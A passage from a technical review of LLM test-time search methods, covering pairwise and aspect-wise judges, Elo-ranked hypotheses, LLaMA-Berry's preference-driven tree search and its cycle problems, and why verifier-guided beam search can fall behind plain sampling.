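| Gemini 3.1 Pro, majority voting | 96.67% | 50.54% | 48.00% | 99.00% | 0.031 |
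| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one generic verdict | 94.67% | 47.31% | 42.67% | 96.00% | 0.051 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five generic verdicts | 95.33% | 49.46% | 43.33% | 96.67% | 0.093 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, five aspects | 98.00% | 54.84% | 49.67% | 98.67% | 0.166 |
| GPT-5.2, majority voting | 66.00% | 26.88% | 12.00% | 52.67% | 1.866 |
| GPT-5.2, one generic verdict | 66.67% | 27.96% | 10.33% | 59.33% | 1.314 |
| GPT-5.2, five generic verdicts | 69.33% | 31.18% | 11.00% | 61.67% | 1.519 |
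| GPT-5.2, five aspects | 82.67% | 39.78% | 15.00% | 70.00% | 1.982 |

Using five generic verdicts per match instead of one raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points. Replacing them with one verdict on each of five aspects added another 2.0 to 13.3 points with the same number of calls. In six of the ten cases, even five generic verdicts did worse than majority voting, which needs no judge. On chess optimality with GPT-5.2, a single generic verdict per match did worse than the 1.378 scored by taking one candidate without selection.

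Guan and Du attribute the difference to correlated errors. A generic judge may miss the same mistake on all five calls, but a judge with different instructions might catch it.

The small gain from repetition fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The aspect instructions may be better questions, since "which solution has fewer mistakes?" is more specific than "which is better?". Accuracy fell when Guan and Du removed aspects one at a time, so no single instruction accounts for the whole gain. But removing an aspect also removes a vote. Asking the best aspect question five times would separate the two effects.

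Developers can also use the aspects to change what the search selects. When Guan and Du added a judge for conciseness and counted its vote three times, the selected AIME solutions became 13% shorter for Gemini and 16% shorter for GPT-5.2. Across the weights they tried, accuracy on AIME and HMMT fell by at most three problems.

### Costs and limits

A knockout among eight candidates takes 70 judge calls, because five judges each compare the solutions in both orders in seven matches. Approval voting takes 40 calls, and each call contains one solution instead of two. When the solutions are much longer than the problem, the judges read 3.5 times as much text in the knockout, and the ratio approaches four with more candidates. A round robin would need 280 calls. The knockout is also slower than approval voting, because its rounds must run one after another.

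The generator and judge came from the same model family in every test except the one with Qwen3-8B, where the judge was also the stronger model. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that make different mistakes from the generator. Most of the tasks have checkable answers, and Guan and Du did not test programming, summaries or long-form writing.

### A judge trained for the knockout

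The aspect-wise method needs no training. In *PairJudge RM*, by contrast, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of maths solutions. The model writes out its reasoning and marks each solution correct or incorrect.

For the training data, Gemini 1.5 Flash judged knockouts among solutions to problems with known answers. It marked both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of its 2.2 million comparisons. After removing badly formatted examples, Liu and colleagues had 432,000 left. Because the examples come from knockouts, they train the model on the kinds of pairs it will judge in use.

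Their knockout groups candidates by final answer and matches only candidates with different answers. If the judge marks both correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both are eliminated. The search stops early when all the survivors share an answer. A common answer therefore has more chances to survive, which gives the method some of the benefit of majority voting. But eliminating both candidates in a match can eventually leave none, and the published algorithm has no fallback for that case.

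The method averaged 73.0% on MATH-500 across three generators and pools of 16 to 64 candidates, compared with 69.4% for majority voting and 66.3% for the best trained scoring model. On the harder Olympiad Bench, its lead over majority voting was smaller, at 33.9% to 32.8%, and majority voting scored higher in two of the nine settings. The generators date from 2024. Guan and Du did not include the trained judge in their comparison.

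Liu and colleagues also trained a judge on the same solutions, shown one at a time. It labelled 56.9% of Olympiad Bench solutions correctly, compared with 64.2% for the pairwise judge. The two solutions in each test pair always had different final answers, so normally at most one could be right. Only the pairwise judge could use this information, but the same information is available in a real knockout.

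### Ranking research hypotheses

Research ideas rarely have a known correct answer to check them against. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that proposes hypotheses and ranks them with Elo ratings. The version in the study uses Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind (2026) announced the paper's publication in *Nature* in May 2026.

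Each new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. The system tends to match similar hypotheses and gives priority to new and highly rated ones. For top-ranked hypotheses, the judge simulates a scientific debate over several turns before it picks a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison, which takes less compute. In a separate test, the debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison and reduced position bias.

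The system then refines or combines the leading hypotheses. It adds the new versions to the tournament as extra entries, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

Gottweis and colleagues divided the hypotheses for 203 research goals into ten equal groups by when the system wrote them. Both the highest rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest group to the latest, so the judge preferred the later hypotheses. But the system summarises patterns from the judge's debates and adds them to the prompts for writing new hypotheses, so ratings could rise because the hypotheses suit the judge better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

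GPQA provides a firmer check because its questions have known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. However, choosing among answers to an exam question is a much narrower task than ranking hypotheses.

Experts also ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and random ordering would give 2.5. The experts' preferences broadly agreed with the systems' Elo ratings. This is weak evidence because there were few goals and the lead was small. It also compares whole systems, so it doesn't test whether a highly rated hypothesis is better than a low-rated one from the same system.

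The laboratory results have a similar gap because they don't include tests of low-ranked hypotheses. Experts chose five drugs from 30 top-ranked suggestions for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. In another test, the top-ranked hypothesis about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria matched a discovery that the researchers had not yet published. These are successes for the system as a whole, but they don't show how much the Elo ranking contributed.

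## Monte Carlo tree search driven by pairwise preferences: LLaMA-Berry

Pairwise verdicts can also guide a tree search. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design, with formulas, settings and pseudocode. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes solutions to maths problems, and a smaller model, Gemma2-2B-Instruct, trained on about 7.8 million pairs of solutions, compares them. As in MCTSr, each node of the tree is a complete solution and each child is a rewrite of its parent.

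### One round of the search

At each fork on the way down the tree, the search takes the child with the highest score under the UCT rule (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees):

score = Q + c·√(ln V / v)

Q is the child's current value, between 0 and 1. V and v are the numbers of visits to the parent and the child. The constant c sets the size of the visit bonus, and Zhang and colleagues use 1.4. If the parent has 16 visits, a child with one visit gets a bonus of 2.3 and a child with 15 visits gets 0.6. That difference is larger than the whole range of Q, so in a small tree the bonus often outweighs the judge's preferences.

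The search stops extending a solution once that solution has two rewrites, at least one of which has a higher value than the solution.

The generator then writes a critique of the selected solution and uses it to write a new one. To evaluate the new solution, the system asks the judge whether one solution to the problem is better than another, and turns the judge's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into P(i ≻ j), the probability that solution i is better than solution j. It records the verdicts in a matrix:

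M(i, j) = 1 if P(i ≻ j) ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

Zhang and colleagues write P(i ≻ j) as a Bradley-Terry formula, which cannot produce a cycle. But the judge reads both solutions in one prompt, and the system never computes a separate strength for each, so cycles are possible. The judge may also answer "Yes" to both "Is a better than b?" and "Is b better than a?", since these are separate prompts.

The next step assumes that preferences are transitive. If i beats k and k beats j, the system records a win for i over j, and continues until there are no more wins to add. The result, C, is called the transitive closure of M. Each solution's Borda count is the number of solutions that it beats in C:

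B(i) = Σ C(i, j)

If two solutions have the same count, i goes ahead of j when P(i ≻ j) is greater than P(j ≻ i). The system then converts the ranking of all n solutions into a quantile score, which is 1 for the first place and 0 for the last:

Q_g(i) = 1 − (rank(i) − 1) / (n − 1)

The value of a solution combines this global score with a local win rate Q_l, based on comparisons with neighbouring nodes in the tree:

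Q(i) = 0.9·Q_g(i) + 0.1·Q_l(i)

The published formula for Q_l is hard to reconcile with that description. As printed, it gives the share of a node's children that beat the node, so a solution would gain value when its rewrites improve on it. The formula is also undefined for a new node, which has no children yet. The weight of 0.1 limits the effect of either problem.

Finally, backpropagation moves the parent's value a tenth of the way towards the new solution's value:

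Q(parent) ← 0.9·Q(parent) + 0.1·Q(new)

The rounds continue until the tree reaches its size limit, and the search returns its solutions as a ranked list.

### How one wrong verdict can tie every solution

If the judge has compared every pair and its verdicts contain no cycle, the transitive closure changes nothing. It can save judge calls by filling in missing comparisons. But if there is a cycle, the closure gives every solution in the cycle a win over every other solution in it.

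Suppose solutions a, b, c and d are listed from best to worst, and the judge gets every comparison right except that it prefers d to a.

| Solution | Wins with correct verdicts | Wins with the one error | Wins after transitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The verdicts now contain a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. Closure therefore gives each solution three wins, which ties the best with the worst. The raw win counts lose much less information, because a and b have two wins each while c and d have one. The judge prefers a to b and c to d, so applying the tie-break to the raw counts would restore the correct order. This example is worked out from the published rule, not taken from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

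After closure, the tie-break can restore the order only if the judge's error depends on the question's phrasing. Suppose the judge outputs "Yes" with probability 0.6 for "Is d better than a?" and 0.8 for "Is a better than d?". The tie-break compares the two probabilities and ranks a ahead of d, which breaks the cycle.

If the judge prefers d in both presentation orders, say with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the tie-break puts d ahead of a. It also puts a ahead of b, b ahead of c and c ahead of d, so the cycle remains. A sorting routine that checks only neighbouring solutions would accept any of the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Which solution ranks first then depends on the order in which they entered the sort.

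A good judge is unlikely to prefer the worst solution to the best, but smaller cycles can merge. If the judge has a 10% chance of error on each pair, independently, closure ties all 16 solutions about 59% of the time. Before closure, the best solution would still average 13.5 wins, the second best 12.7 and the worst 1.5. Real errors are more common between solutions of similar quality, and an error between two neighbours in the ranking creates no cycle on its own, so the true rate of complete ties could be lower.

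The pseudocode follows a different rule from the text. It also copies losses (if i loses to k and k loses to j, then i loses to j), and an inferred result can overwrite the judge's own verdict. In the example, the outcome depends on which solution comes first in the matrix:

| First solution in the matrix | Final order |
|---|---|
| a | d, a, b, c |
| b or c | a, b, c, d (correct) |
| d | b, c, d, a |

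If a comes first, b's win over d turns into a loss because b loses to a and a loses to d. The same happens to c's win over d, so d finishes with three wins. This rule leaves no tie to show that the verdicts conflict. The text and the pseudocode differ, so how the tested system handled cycles is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their ranking converges to the true one as the number of verdicts per pair grows. For a noisy judge, the proof assumes that verdicts are independent and that the judge favours the better solution in every pair by a margin of at least m. With m = 0.2 and 16 solutions, a 95% guarantee requires 106 verdicts per pair. But the search reads the judge's probability directly, so asking again should return almost the same number. A persistent preference for d over a also violates the margin assumption.

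### From a wrong rank to the next rewrite

A wrong rank first affects the search by changing the solution's own value. Suppose c is the root solution, b and d are rewrites of c, and a is a new rewrite of b. The root has four visits, b has two and d has one. The table compares the correct ranking with the misranking d, a, b, c. It leaves out the local win rate and assumes that the system recalculates every quantile after adding a.

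| | Correct ranking | Misranking |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile score of a | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Quantile score of b | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Quantile score of d | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Value of b after backpropagation from a | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Selection score of b, with a bonus of 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Selection score of d, with a bonus of 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| Branch that the search extends next | b | d |

Because of the misranking, the generator starts rewriting the worst solution instead of continuing to improve the branch that contains the two best.

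The search can recover if the judge's later verdicts are right. Suppose each rewrite of d gets a value of 0 and the other values stay fixed. Each rewrite reduces d's value by a tenth and also shrinks its visit bonus, so the search returns to b after three rewrites. Losing three rewrites is substantial in a search of 16 rounds. If the judge also overrates the rewrites of d, the search stays there longer.

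The error has less effect further up the tree. Raising a new solution's value from 0 to 1 raises its parent's value by 0.1. If the system applies the same update at the next level, the grandparent's value rises by 0.01.

A wrong verdict can also stop the search from extending a good solution. If b has two rewrites and both are worse, b should stay open for another attempt. But if the judge ranks one of them above b, b counts as fully explored, and the search can't rewrite it again unless the ranking changes.

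In LLaMA-Berry the judge's verdicts don't directly affect what the critique contains. Zhou and colleagues' system, which rewrites a pool of programs without building a tree, also gives the generator the judge's written reasons as feedback. A mistaken verdict there can therefore affect both which programs survive and how the generator changes them.

### Why the values change as the tree grows

A solution's quantile score depends on the other solutions in the tree. Four solutions a, b, c and d, ranked from best to worst, score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the generator adds a fifth that is worse than all of them, b rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and c from 0.33 to 0.50, although neither solution has changed. If the fifth is better than all of them, a drops from 1 to 0.75.

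Early ranking errors therefore distort scores the most. Ranking a solution two places too high adds 0.67 to its score when there are four solutions, but only 0.13 when there are 16.

Backpropagation also combines values from different times. A score of 0.67 means second place among four solutions but sixth among 16. Keeping old values therefore means comparing numbers that refer to different sets of solutions, while replacing every value with a fresh quantile erases the updates each parent received from its rewrites. The pseudocode calculates the new solution's value and updates its parent, but it doesn't specify what happens to the other solutions' values.

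A quantile also doesn't measure absolute quality. The best of 16 wrong solutions still scores 1, so the score can't signal that the search should try a completely different approach. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about ranks in *GLIDE*, a tree search in which several language models propose steps. A step may rank highly only because the model that wrote it has recently produced weak steps. *GLIDE* therefore combines the rank with a raw score using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. For example, a step with the top rank of 1 but a raw score of 0.3 gets 0.46.

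GLIDE calculates the raw score from the generator's internal activity and its confidence in each word, so it needs no judge calls. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, it answered 73% correctly, compared with 59% for an earlier system with the same models and search budget. The two systems differ in their whole method of evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the harmonic mean contributes.

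### What the LLaMA-Berry scores measure

Zhang and colleagues tested the preference model by replacing it with self-scoring, in which the generator scores its own solutions. With either scoring method, the search rewrites complete solutions. Results marked 8 or 16 come from searches with that many rollouts, or rounds of search.

| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
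|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% | 46.2% | 2 of 30 |
| One critique and rewrite | 84.4% | 55.4% | 3 of 30 |
| Tree search with self-scoring, 8 | 82.0% | 37.2% | 2 of 30 |
| Tree search with self-scoring, 16 | 81.4% | 36.4% | 2 of 30 |
| Tree search with the preference model, 8 | 95.0% | 69.0% | 5 of 30 |
| Tree search with the preference model, 16 | 96.1% | 76.6% | 8 of 30 |

The six extra AIME problems are a small sample, but a gain of 40 percentage points on the 500 problems of MATH-500 is far too large to be due to chance.

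The tree-search figures are rm@k scores, not the accuracy of the search's final answer. An appendix defines rm@k as pass@k with the solutions sorted by the judge's score, so a problem counts as solved if at least one of the top k solutions is correct. With 16 rollouts and k = 16, the top k includes essentially every solution the search produced, so a problem can count as solved even if the judge ranks the correct solution last.

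Under that definition, the result is evidence that the preference model helps the search produce a correct solution somewhere in the tree, but not that the judge can pick it out. The gap between producing a correct solution and selecting it can be large. With the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, majority voting over 16 rollouts gave 39.6%, while rm@16 was 63.8%. A system that has to return one answer would need a very good selection rule to get close to the higher figure.

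Zhang and colleagues also write that LLaMA-Berry, which solved 8 AIME problems, outperformed every commercial model except OpenAI's o1 series. That comparison counts a problem as solved if any of LLaMA-Berry's 16 solutions is correct, whereas most of the other models had one attempt.

The self-scoring results don't fit the appendix's definition well. If any correct solution in the tree counts, the score should normally rise with more rollouts, but it fell slightly on GSM8K and MATH-500. The MATH-500 score was also lower than the accuracy of a single answer. These searches may have started from unusually poor solutions, or Zhang and colleagues may have counted only the top-ranked solution in these rows. If they counted only the top-ranked solution, much of the preference model's apparent gain would come from scoring its results more generously.

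The ablation also gives little evidence about cycles. Replacing self-scoring with the preference model changes three things at once: a trained judge replaces an untrained one, comparisons replace scores, and the closure and quantile steps are added. A test of the closure would keep the same judge and problems but rank the solutions by raw wins. It would also need to count the cycles, since the two rankings differ only when comparisons are missing or contradictory.

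### Averaged judges and human corrections in VIDEE

Some later tree searches avoid preference cycles by using absolute scores. *VIDEE*, by Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025), helps people plan how to analyze large text collections. Each node in its search tree is one task, such as finding the main topics or measuring sentiment, and a path through the tree is a complete plan. In each round, the search adds two possible next tasks.

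Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, each score every task from 1 to 5 on three criteria: whether it is simple enough to be one step, whether it follows from the previous task, and how important it is to the goal. The system averages their scores. If two judges give a task 4 and the third mistakenly gives it 1, the average is 3.

The value of a path is the geometric mean of the values of its tasks, so one weak task lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. Three tasks with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0.55. If the judges gave the third task 0.2 by mistake and it deserves 0.9, that single error lowers the value of the whole path from 0.9 to 0.55. Backpropagation then carries the lower value to the earlier tasks in the path.

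The user can pause the search after each round to correct such an error. They can change a score, redefine a criterion, delete a branch or choose which task to extend next. If the user explains a changed score, the system includes the explanation as an example in later judging prompts. One correction can therefore prevent the judges from repeating an error elsewhere in the tree, while averaging their scores can't remove an error they all make. A mistaken correction can spread in the same way.

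Lee and colleagues compared the system's plans with those from two published text-analysis systems, but without human intervention, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the corrections help.

### Checking the judge against test results

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) also use pairwise judging in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT), but combine it with test results. Each node in their tree is a version of a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. Each child is a modified version of its parent's code. Testing one version on 50 programming tasks costs about $6. Having the judge compare it with up to ten of the strongest existing versions costs about 44 cents, so the search can use the judge's verdicts until the test results are available.

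SIFT fits a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons and uses only the resulting ranks. In the four-solution example, this model would give a and b equal strength, above c and d, so the single wrong verdict would not create a tie among all four. The search chooses version i as the next parent with probability

P(i) ∝ exp(−α·r_judge − β·r_test − η·ln(1 + v))

r_judge is the judge's ranking of the version, r_test is its rank on the test tasks, and v is the number of times the search has already chosen it. The constants α, β and η set the weight of each term. If the judge ranks a weak version too highly, a poor test result can later reduce the version's chance of selection. Until that result is available, the search uses the parent's test accuracy.

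Fu and colleagues tried the method with and without a judge on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The starting agent solved 29.2% of the tasks. The best agent from the search without a judge also solved 29.2%, while the agent that GPT-5.4 ranked first in the search it judged solved 36.7%. Each figure is an average of three full evaluations of the same agent, but each search was run only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

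The weaker judge, GPT-5, was almost as good as GPT-5.4 at ranking the whole tree but much worse at ordering the best agents. Over 20 fully tested agents, the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the test results was 0.71 for GPT-5 and 0.72 for GPT-5.4. Among each judge's own top five, GPT-5's ranking matched the test results on half of the pairs, as expected from guessing, while GPT-5.4's matched on all of them. Five agents form only ten pairs, so these rates are rough. The best agent in GPT-5's search still solved 34.5% of the tasks, but GPT-5 did not rank it first.

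In a separate test with Qwen3-480B as the judge, asking about each pair in both orders made little difference. When the judge read the full code of both agents, the correlation with test accuracy was 0.68 with one order and 0.67 with both, at almost twice the cost. Showing the full code instead of a list of changes raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.68. These correlations cover 50 agents from one search, so they don't rule out a position bias that matters in close comparisons between the best agents.

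## When guided tree search falls behind plain sampling

In the LLaMA-Berry example, the search returned to a neglected branch after three wasted rewrites. Beam search can't go back like this. In each round, the generator writes several possible next steps, a verifier scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the few with the highest scores (the beam) and deletes the rest. If it deletes every partial solution that could still lead to the correct answer, it can't recover.

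### How pruning errors accumulate

Suppose that at each step the search has a 90% chance of keeping at least one partial solution that can still lead to the correct answer. If the steps are independent, the chance that such a solution remains after ten steps is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With a 95% chance per step it is about 60%, and with 99% it is about 90%.

Plain sampling has no such ceiling, because the generator finishes every solution. If 5% of its attempts are correct, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 37% with nine attempts and 81% with 32. A search that loses the correct path on most problems can therefore start ahead of plain sampling but fall behind as the number of attempts grows.

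Assuming that the verifier's errors are independent across steps may be too pessimistic. If it deletes the correct path at the first step on 10% of problems and never deletes it on the rest, the path survives on 90% of problems, however many steps the search takes.

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) study search guided by a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score individual reasoning steps. They prove that the risks multiply over depth when the search keeps one partial solution per step. They also show that generating more candidates can make selection worse, as in best-of-N, because some of the added candidates may be wrong but score very high.

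Suppose there are 50 wrong partial solutions, and each has a 2% chance of outscoring every viable one. A search that keeps only the top candidate then keeps a wrong one at least 64% of the time. A beam of four loses every viable candidate only if at least four wrong ones outscore them all, which happens 1.8% of the time if their errors are independent. Over ten steps, the search keeps a viable path 84% of the time. But if the 50 candidates are near-copies of one mistake, their scores will rise together, and the beam may fill with four versions of that mistake.

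### The scaling-flaws experiments

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with plain sampling as both produce more solutions. Its two verifiers were trained scoring models, not prompted judges. One was a PRM, and the other was an outcome value model (OVM), which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the correct answer.

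Yu and colleagues tuned the generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on problems from GSM8K or MATH. They compared the methods by coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, using one to 32 finished solutions from each method. In two further settings, they excluded MATH problems of difficulty level 4 or level 5 from the training data and tested on the excluded level.

The table gives guided search's lead over plain sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points with one solution, but was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, plain sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

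| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 11.6 | −3.1 | 8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | 23.0 | −6.0 | 18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | 21.3 | −15.6 | 12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | 17.7 | −19.3 | 13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 7.0 | −23.9 | 2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | 14.1 | −25.8 | 8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | 1.2 | −32.8 | 5.0 | −39.1 |

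The comparison favored the search in one respect, because the search generated far more text than plain sampling for the same number of finished solutions. It wrote eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept. With the beam fixed at eight, raising the number of candidates from 16 to 128 did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it.

Coverage is also a hard test for beam search because solutions that descend from the same few partial solutions share their early steps, so they offer fewer distinct attempts. Coverage counts a correct solution even if no verifier would pick it. The large gaps at 32 solutions therefore matter most when a reliable check can identify a correct solution, as in theorem proving, and they don't prove that beam search returns worse single answers.

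The larger losses on untrained levels are not entirely the verifier's fault either, because the generator hadn't trained on those levels.

### Where the correct paths went

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined OVM-guided searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They completed every partial solution 16 times and called it viable if any completion reached the correct answer. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches had produced viable partial solutions and then deleted them all, most often when few of the candidates were viable. In the rest, the generator had produced no viable partial solutions at some step. The split is approximate, because a partial solution with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of failing all 16 completions.

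The first remedy was to draw the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to stay. The higher the temperature setting, the less the scores matter. At a temperature of 10, if the scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is at most about 10% more likely to be drawn than the worst. Even this nearly random choice kept a viable partial solution more often than the verifier's top eight did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on each untrained level. The largest gain, 11.8 points, came at a temperature of 1 on untrained level 4.

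A likely explanation is that eight random candidates are more varied than the top eight. But pruning completely at random would defeat the purpose of having a verifier.

The second remedy was to complete each partial solution once and have the same verifier score the completed solution. Using this score alone improved results by 1.7 to 6.0 points, but weighting it equally with the original score lowered the MATH result by 0.8 points. Yu and colleagues measured both remedies at the pruning steps, so the gains do not measure additional problems solved.

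The same mechanism applies to prompted judges, since it requires only that the verifier sometimes ranks all the viable candidates too low, but the size of the losses is specific to these verifiers and generators.

### Keeping varied candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy keeps the scores but subtracts a penalty when the chosen partial solutions resemble one another:

total score − B·√(sum of similarities)

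The sum runs over all ordered pairs, including each candidate with itself, and similarity is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones. B reflects how large the verifier's errors might be. Suppose two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.89, a different approach scores 0.80, and B is 0.3. The two near-copies together get 1.79 − 0.60 = 1.19, while the first near-copy and the different approach together get 1.70 − 0.42 = 1.28, so the search keeps the more varied pair. If similar candidates have similar errors, the penalty is the most that those errors could add to the total.

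Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small generators from 2024, at budgets of 16 and 64. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of PRM-guided beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and beat best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points. They report average improvements of 17% to 35%, but these are relative gains. The largest come from AIME sets with only 30 problems each.

Without the penalty, beam search beat best-of-N in five of 16 comparisons, lost in nine and tied in two. With Phi-3.5-mini and a budget of 64, beam search won on all four benchmarks, so a larger budget doesn't always favour plain sampling when the system returns one answer.

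### Returning to a neglected branch

MCTS does not permanently delete branches, but its exploration constant determines how soon it returns to one the verifier scored too low. Suppose the verifier gives the right branch a value of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.9, each has been visited once, and the values stay fixed. With LLaMA-Berry's constant of 1.4, the search returns to the right branch once the parent node has five visits, but with a constant of 0.3, it does not return until the parent has 413.

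Exploration also uses up the token budget. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) shows example trees in which standard MCTS, with a budget of 20,000 tokens, was still extending nodes near the root late in the search and had too few tokens left to finish promising branches. The paper proposes a version that explores widely at first and then concentrates on depth.

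*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared the methods on 23 maths benchmarks, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching process reward model (PRM). Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and MCTS 71.2%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. At least one of eight plain samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so even without pruning, the PRM often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

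The PRM was least reliable when pruning starts. Its score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. In Cinquin and colleagues' version of MCTS, the generator finished each solution before the PRM scored it, which may explain why MCTS had the best average rank among the tree searches. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution in the tree, reached only 46.0%.

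### JETTS: language-model judges in three roles

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested ten language-model judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, JETTS, pairs the judges with eight generators on maths, programming and instruction-following tasks.

In reranking, the judge chooses among ten complete answers, one of them generated greedily, by always taking the most probable next word. In beam search, which is used only for maths and code, each line is a step, and the judge keeps five of ten partial solutions. Most judges compare every pair of candidates in both reranking and beam search. In revision, the judge criticises an answer and the generator may rewrite it up to nine times. The judge then picks among the versions.

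The score for reranking and beam search is normalised helpfulness, which works like Landesberg's recovery but measures gains over the greedy answer instead of a random choice. If greedy answers are right 60% of the time and a perfect selector would reach 80%, a helpfulness of 0.138 means the method is right 62.8% of the time. The score for revision is its result divided by the better of the greedy and reranked results, so a value below 1 means one of those simpler methods did better.

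| Verifier | Reranking | Beam search | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Best trained model for complete answers | 0.113 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | – | 0.195 | – |
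| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

The two best judges beat the trained scoring models at reranking complete answers, but in beam search a trained PRM a tenth of their size beat them both. Judging partial answers therefore seems to be a separate skill from judging complete ones, although the two columns cover different tasks and their values aren't directly comparable.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues also had the generator finish each partial solution before the judge saw it. On maths this helped seven of the ten judges and the PRM, sometimes doubling or tripling their helpfulness. On code it helped five judges and hurt five. The judges that benefited were mostly those already good at reranking complete answers.

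Many judges had difficulty evaluating even complete answers. No judge reliably beat majority voting on GSM8K and MATH, and judges about a tenth of the generator's size made its maths results worse on average. Much of this weakness doesn't show in RewardBench scores. Skywork-Critic's 8B and 70B versions differ by only 4 points on that benchmark, perhaps because the two answers in each pair come from different generators and the judge can use differences in style.

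No judge's critiques led to better results than both simpler methods. Zhou, Xu and colleagues read over 100 revisions and found that judges praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow and criticised correct ones for minor style issues. This sometimes led the generator to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the final choice was most often the original answer.

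### What newer judges change

A newer judge overcame part of the weakness seen in JETTS. In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), FARE-20B was the only judge to improve on greedy answers for every generator and benchmark tested. FARE-8B still struggled to help larger generators on the harder benchmarks.

The negative result on revision does not hold everywhere. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested judges on open-ended tasks, and judge-guided revision improved the answers in every setting. Best-of-N also improved steadily with more candidates. Beam search improved with larger budgets and beat direct generation in most comparisons, but it did worse than direct generation with Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions, especially at small budgets. The tasks, judges and prompts all differ from those in JETTS, so stronger models may explain only part of the difference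 in results.

The choice of generator may also matter. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) argues that deep search with light guidance suits models whose answers vary little, while models with more varied answers need a strong external signal, such as a trained PRM. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives guarantees for a beam search that applies its external reward model only to complete solutions. The search prunes partial solutions using the generator's own probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, so it relies on those probabilities to favour the right path.

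### Mechanical checks on partial solutions

Some mechanical checks make pruning safe. In *VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes programs in Dafny and Coq, where software can check a proof that the code has a stated property. The model extends a program until the checker can assess it. If the checker rejects the extension, the search doesn't add it to the tree and passes a value of −1 to the parent. If the checker accepts it, the value is +1.

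In their setting, no continuation can fix a program that has failed the check, so deleting it never removes a correct path, and the 0.9 in the earlier calculation becomes 1. Each node also has a "widen" option that lets the search return to it and try another continuation.

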